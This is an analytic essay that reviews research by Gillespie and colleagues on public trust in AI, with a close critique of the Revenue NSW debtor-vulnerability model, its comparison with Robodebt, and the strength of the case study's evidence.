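Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *Trust in AI*, report on a survey of 17,193 people in 17 countries. The team's 2023 report with KPMG used the same survey, so the chapter and that report count as one source of evidence. Trust in AI was low, particularly in advanced economies. Most people expected benefits from AI, but people in every country also shared concerns about its risks, and Lockey and Gillespie attribute the low trust to these concerns.

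That explanation accounts for the overall level of trust better than the gap between countries. If Americans and Indians worry about AI to a similar degree, Americans' lower trust must come from something that differs between the two countries, such as how much people expect to gain from AI or how well they think the law protects them.

The "trust-supporting mechanisms" in the chapter's subtitle are forms of governance that people endorse. In an article for The Conversation about AI at work, Gillespie, Curtis and colleagues (2023) list accuracy monitoring, codes of conduct, independent ethics boards and international standards. As in the five-country survey, people said such measures would increase their trust, but the team did not test whether the measures actually increase it.

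Researchers can also look for mechanisms by modelling which beliefs predict trust, as the team did in its 2020 Australian survey. Suppose people who think the law protects them from AI score one point higher on a seven-point trust scale than people who don't. A new law might raise trust by a point, by less or not at all. Trusting AI may lead people to think the law protects them, or people who trust institutions in general may rate both the law and AI highly. A model can adjust only for what the survey measured, such as age and education. Changing a belief that strongly predicts trust may therefore do little to raise it.

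An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers could tell a random half of respondents that an independent body had audited a hospital's AI system, then compare the two halves' willingness to rely on it. An even better study would introduce audits in some hospitals before others and observe what patients do.

A newer article by Gillespie and co-authors, "Public Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care," also covers health care. The University of Melbourne lists it among her 2026 journal articles. The team's 2025 survey asked some respondents about health care AI, but the article may use different data.

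### How Revenue NSW came to use AI

In *How to Demonstrate Trustworthy Use of AI in Public Services*, Smith, Gillespie and colleagues (2026) studied the practices of Revenue NSW, which collects taxes, fines and fees for the Australian state of New South Wales. When a debt is long overdue, the agency can issue a garnishee order, which takes the money directly from the debtor's bank account.

Staff originally issued these orders by hand. Automation raised the number from 6,905 in 2010 to 1.6 million in 2018, although only 2% of the orders succeeded. The automated process did not account for whether a debtor could afford to lose the money. Complaints and bad press followed, and the state Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, opened an inquiry. The Ombudsman found that the law left each garnishee order to an official's discretion, so a fully automated process was unlawful.

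In 2018 the department introduced a machine learning model to find vulnerable debtors before taking their money. The model compares each debtor with people whom staff already know to be vulnerable, using more than 20 attributes, such as age, address, type of offence, amount owed and any known time in prison. It then estimates how likely the debtor is to be vulnerable. Analysts found that people's ability to repay dropped sharply once this likelihood passed 70%, and used that analysis to set a threshold. The department takes anyone above the threshold off the garnishee list.

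Suppose a man with several unpaid fines has recently left prison and has no job. Under the old process, an order could have emptied his account just before his rent was due. The model now removes him from the list, and a caseworker phones him. She may let him work off the debt through a training course or drug treatment. She can overrule the model if she finds that he can easily pay.

### The six approaches

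Smith and colleagues identify six approaches that they think made the system trustworthy and helped people to trust it. They call the first a benevolent, customer-centric purpose, meaning that the department used AI to spare people harm. One of the system's developers said this purpose made it "incredibly easy" to win trust, and that a model for targeting garnishee orders would have been "a completely different story". The purpose also suited the department, because its own data showed that chasing people who could never pay took a lot of work and brought in little money.

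"Radical honesty" meant telling stakeholders about the system's flaws early and asking them what the department had missed. Managers met regularly with the Ombudsman, union delegates and Legal Aid, which gives free or cheap legal help to people who can't afford a lawyer. Some employees feared for their jobs, so one leader held fortnightly question sessions and admitted when they didn't have an answer yet. According to a senior leader, this openness lowered trust at first and raised it later. Calibrated trust should drop at first, because people who learn about real flaws have good reason to be cautious until someone fixes them.

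The department also sought advice from caseworkers, lawyers and specialists in privacy, ethics and human rights. Data scientists sat with the caseworkers, listened to their calls and asked how they could tell that someone was homeless or experiencing domestic violence. The department built the system in-house, so managers could question the people who had made it. This was also cheap, at an estimated opportunity cost of A$200,000.

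The developers chose decision trees because a person can trace their steps, although neural networks are often more accurate. They trained the model on two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. Rigorous testing and monitoring continued after the launch. A fixed version handles daily work while a second version keeps learning in the background. Staff compare the two at least every three months and replace the fixed version only if the other is more accurate and still explainable. This prevents the rules from changing unnoticed between one debtor and the next.

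The developers left out gender and ethnicity, neither of which improved the predictions. The model could still be biased, because a debtor's address can be a rough proxy for ethnicity. The department would need data on ethnicity to check whether the model misses vulnerable people more often in some groups than in others.

To preserve human discretion, caseworkers rather than the model decided what happened to the people it flagged. The remaining approach is to align AI use with the "authorising environment", meaning the laws, ministers, regulators and internal rules that give an agency its authority. Revenue NSW took legal advice and commissioned independent audits. It also asked for a law change to remove its power to imprison people for unpaid fines. Giving up a power is better evidence of good intentions than publishing principles, because an agency that wanted to keep threatening people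 would be unlikely to give up the means to do so.

### The contrast with Robodebt

Smith and colleagues compare the case with Robodebt. Two of them, Rinta-Kahila and Gillespie, had analysed the scheme in a 2021 article, "Algorithmic decision-making and system destructiveness".

The federal agency Centrelink introduced Robodebt in 2016 to recover welfare overpayments. The system often spread a person's annual income evenly across the year, which produced false debts. For example, a woman might earn A$26,000 in six months of work and then lawfully claim benefits for the other six. Averaging would make it look as if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while she was on benefits. The agency would then expect her to prove she did not owe the money.

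| | Robodebt | Revenue NSW's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Recover money from welfare recipients | Stop automatic orders against vulnerable debtors |
| Effect of wrongly flagging someone | A person receives a demand for money she doesn't owe | A person who could pay avoids an order |
| Consultation | Leaders left out key groups and ignored criticism | Managers sought criticism during development |
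| Technology | Fixed rules with unrealistic assumptions | Machine learning, with regular checks |
| Law | The scheme was unlawful, and leaders dismissed warnings | The department took legal advice and gave up some powers |

Two agencies can behave very differently even when both use software to deal with debtors. This comparison cannot show which difference between the systems mattered most, because they differ in almost every respect. The difference in purpose alone could explain much of the result, because people have little reason to oppose a system that can only spare them a penalty, even if its makers consulted nobody.

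Revenue NSW's own earlier automation is a closer match for Robodebt. Both systems took action against people without anyone considering their circumstances, and both turned out to be unlawful. The AI model was partly a fix for harm that the department's simpler software had caused. Robodebt used no machine learning, so the comparison is more relevant to how agencies automate decisions than to the features of AI that the 2021 review describes.

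### Was the system as safe as it seemed?

In a 2018 test on 250,000 customers, the model was 96% accurate at identifying people whom staff would have judged vulnerable. This measures agreement with staff, who can also miss people. The figure is also hard to interpret because vulnerability is rare. The department had identified about 46,000 vulnerable people among more than three million customers, or roughly 1.5%, so a model that flagged nobody would agree with staff about 98.5% of the time.

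The figure more likely means that the model found 96% of the people whom staff would have flagged. That would be a good result, but it could still come with many false alarms. If the model also wrongly flagged 4% of everyone else, it would flag about 118,000 people who were not vulnerable and only 44,000 who were. The department did find that the model wrongly flagged a lot of people as vulnerable. (The case study calls these errors "false negatives" in one place and "false positives" in another. The second term is the usual one.)

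Smith and colleagues argue that the design was fail-safe because neither kind of error could disadvantage a debtor. This is true of false alarms, which at worst let someone avoid an order. But vulnerable people whom the model misses stay on the list and may lose money they need, just as they could under the old process.

Some of them may be especially easy to miss. The developers excluded people from the training data if the department knew too little about them to judge whether they were vulnerable. That is sensible for training, but vulnerable people often have little contact with government departments, so a newcomer in serious trouble with one fine and no history may look much like anyone else.

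For several years, human review was also weaker for these people. A caseworker contacts the people the model flags when deciding whether to spare them, but everyone else goes through a separate check, which the department added in 2019. In this check, an official looked at a summary report with a set of traffic lights and approved the orders to take someone's money if all the lights were green. The department revised the report over four years because of concerns that officials were "rubber-stamping" the orders.

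Robodebt's leaders also claimed that staff exercised discretion, although they had told staff to accept the system's calculations and discourage people from contesting them. Although Revenue NSW tried to fix its process, both cases show that requiring human approval achieves little if the approver has no time or information to disagree.

### Did the six approaches create the trust?

The case was one of eight that the team studied. The researchers selected it because the system was widely accepted and the state government considered it exemplary. Selecting a successful case is reasonable for finding good practice, but it is a poor way to test whether the practice causes success, because agencies whose systems failed may also have consulted widely and tested carefully. Only a comparison that includes failed systems could show whether the six approaches make success more likely.

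The team found the same approaches in several other public sector cases. It also noticed that every agency with a trusted AI system had first spent years improving its data and its treatment of customers. The six approaches may depend on these earlier improvements, or the improvements may explain much of the trust that the paper credits to the approaches.

The strongest sign of public acceptance is a fall in complaints. The Ombudsman received 214 actionable complaints about garnishee orders in 2015–16 and 28 in 2019–20, a drop of 87%, and attributed the drop to the model. But the department also began leaving a minimum balance in every account in 2016, which protects all debtors directly, and added human approval in 2019. Yearly figures would help separate the effects of these changes from the model's. If most of the fall came before 2018, the model could not have caused it.

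Fewer complaints don't necessarily mean more trust, either. A debtor who is spared because of the model may never learn that it exists, and so can't trust or distrust it. The drop in complaints is better evidence that the department was doing less harm, which arguably matters more.

Other government agencies gave better evidence of trust by sharing sensitive data about their customers with Revenue NSW. They would also have faced the consequences if the department had misused the data, so sharing it fits the team's definition of trust as accepting vulnerability more closely than any survey answer does.

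The government's praise is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Revenue NSW's system was one of the first trial cases for the state's AI assurance framework and helped to shape that framework. The same government then found that the system met its ethics principles. The outside experts involved in that process may still have judged the system strictly.

Smith and colleagues expect the six approaches to work in other countries and sectors, with some adaptation. They cite the team's 2025 survey, in which 83% of people said they would be more willing to trust AI if such safeguards were in place. This shows that the approaches are popular, but not that they work. The paper also suggests that aligning AI with the law may matter more in advanced economies, because people there are more likely to consider existing safeguards inadequate. That is possible, but people who distrust their institutions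 might be just as sceptical of new rules.

### What the interviews and documents can show

The researchers interviewed 14 people between October 2021 and October 2022, three to four years after the launch. Seven worked for Revenue NSW, six as leaders and one as an engineer. The others were a politician responsible for the system and six central government officials, including privacy and information regulators. The 2021 review had called for field studies that cover several stakeholder groups. This study does, but it leaves out debtors, who had the most to lose, because the team could not contact them for privacy reasons.

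Most of the interviewees had built, run, funded or overseen the system, so they had an interest in describing it as a success. They may also have remembered their choices as more deliberate than they were. The department helped arrange the interviews, and its staff checked the paper for accuracy before a senior executive approved it for publication. Such checks catch factual errors, but they may also discourage harsh criticism. A grant tied to the University of Melbourne–KPMG Chair in Trust helped pay for the research, so KPMG's connection with the team extends beyond the surveys.

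Interviews with insiders are still good evidence of how the department worked. The developers know why they rejected neural networks and how often they compare the two versions of the model. Insiders' accounts are most credible when they are unflattering, such as when a leader says that honesty initially reduced trust or that staff were hostile to automation. An agency planning a similar system could copy the quarterly comparisons or the sessions with caseworkers without accepting every claim about their effect on trust.

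The documents add evidence over which the department had no control. The Ombudsman's 2024 report, for example, includes the concern that human approval was only a formality, and records that he ended his investigation because the department's response satisfied him. Together, the documents and interviews make it fairly clear that a public agency changed a harmful process, used an explainable model to do it and persuaded a sceptical watchdog.

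The 2022 paper argues that organisations should act before the law forces them to. Revenue NSW went further than the law required when it gave up its power to imprison people, but it reformed its debt collection only after complaints, bad publicity and an official inquiry. The case is therefore at least as good an argument for a strong Ombudsman as for voluntary action by organisations that use AI.
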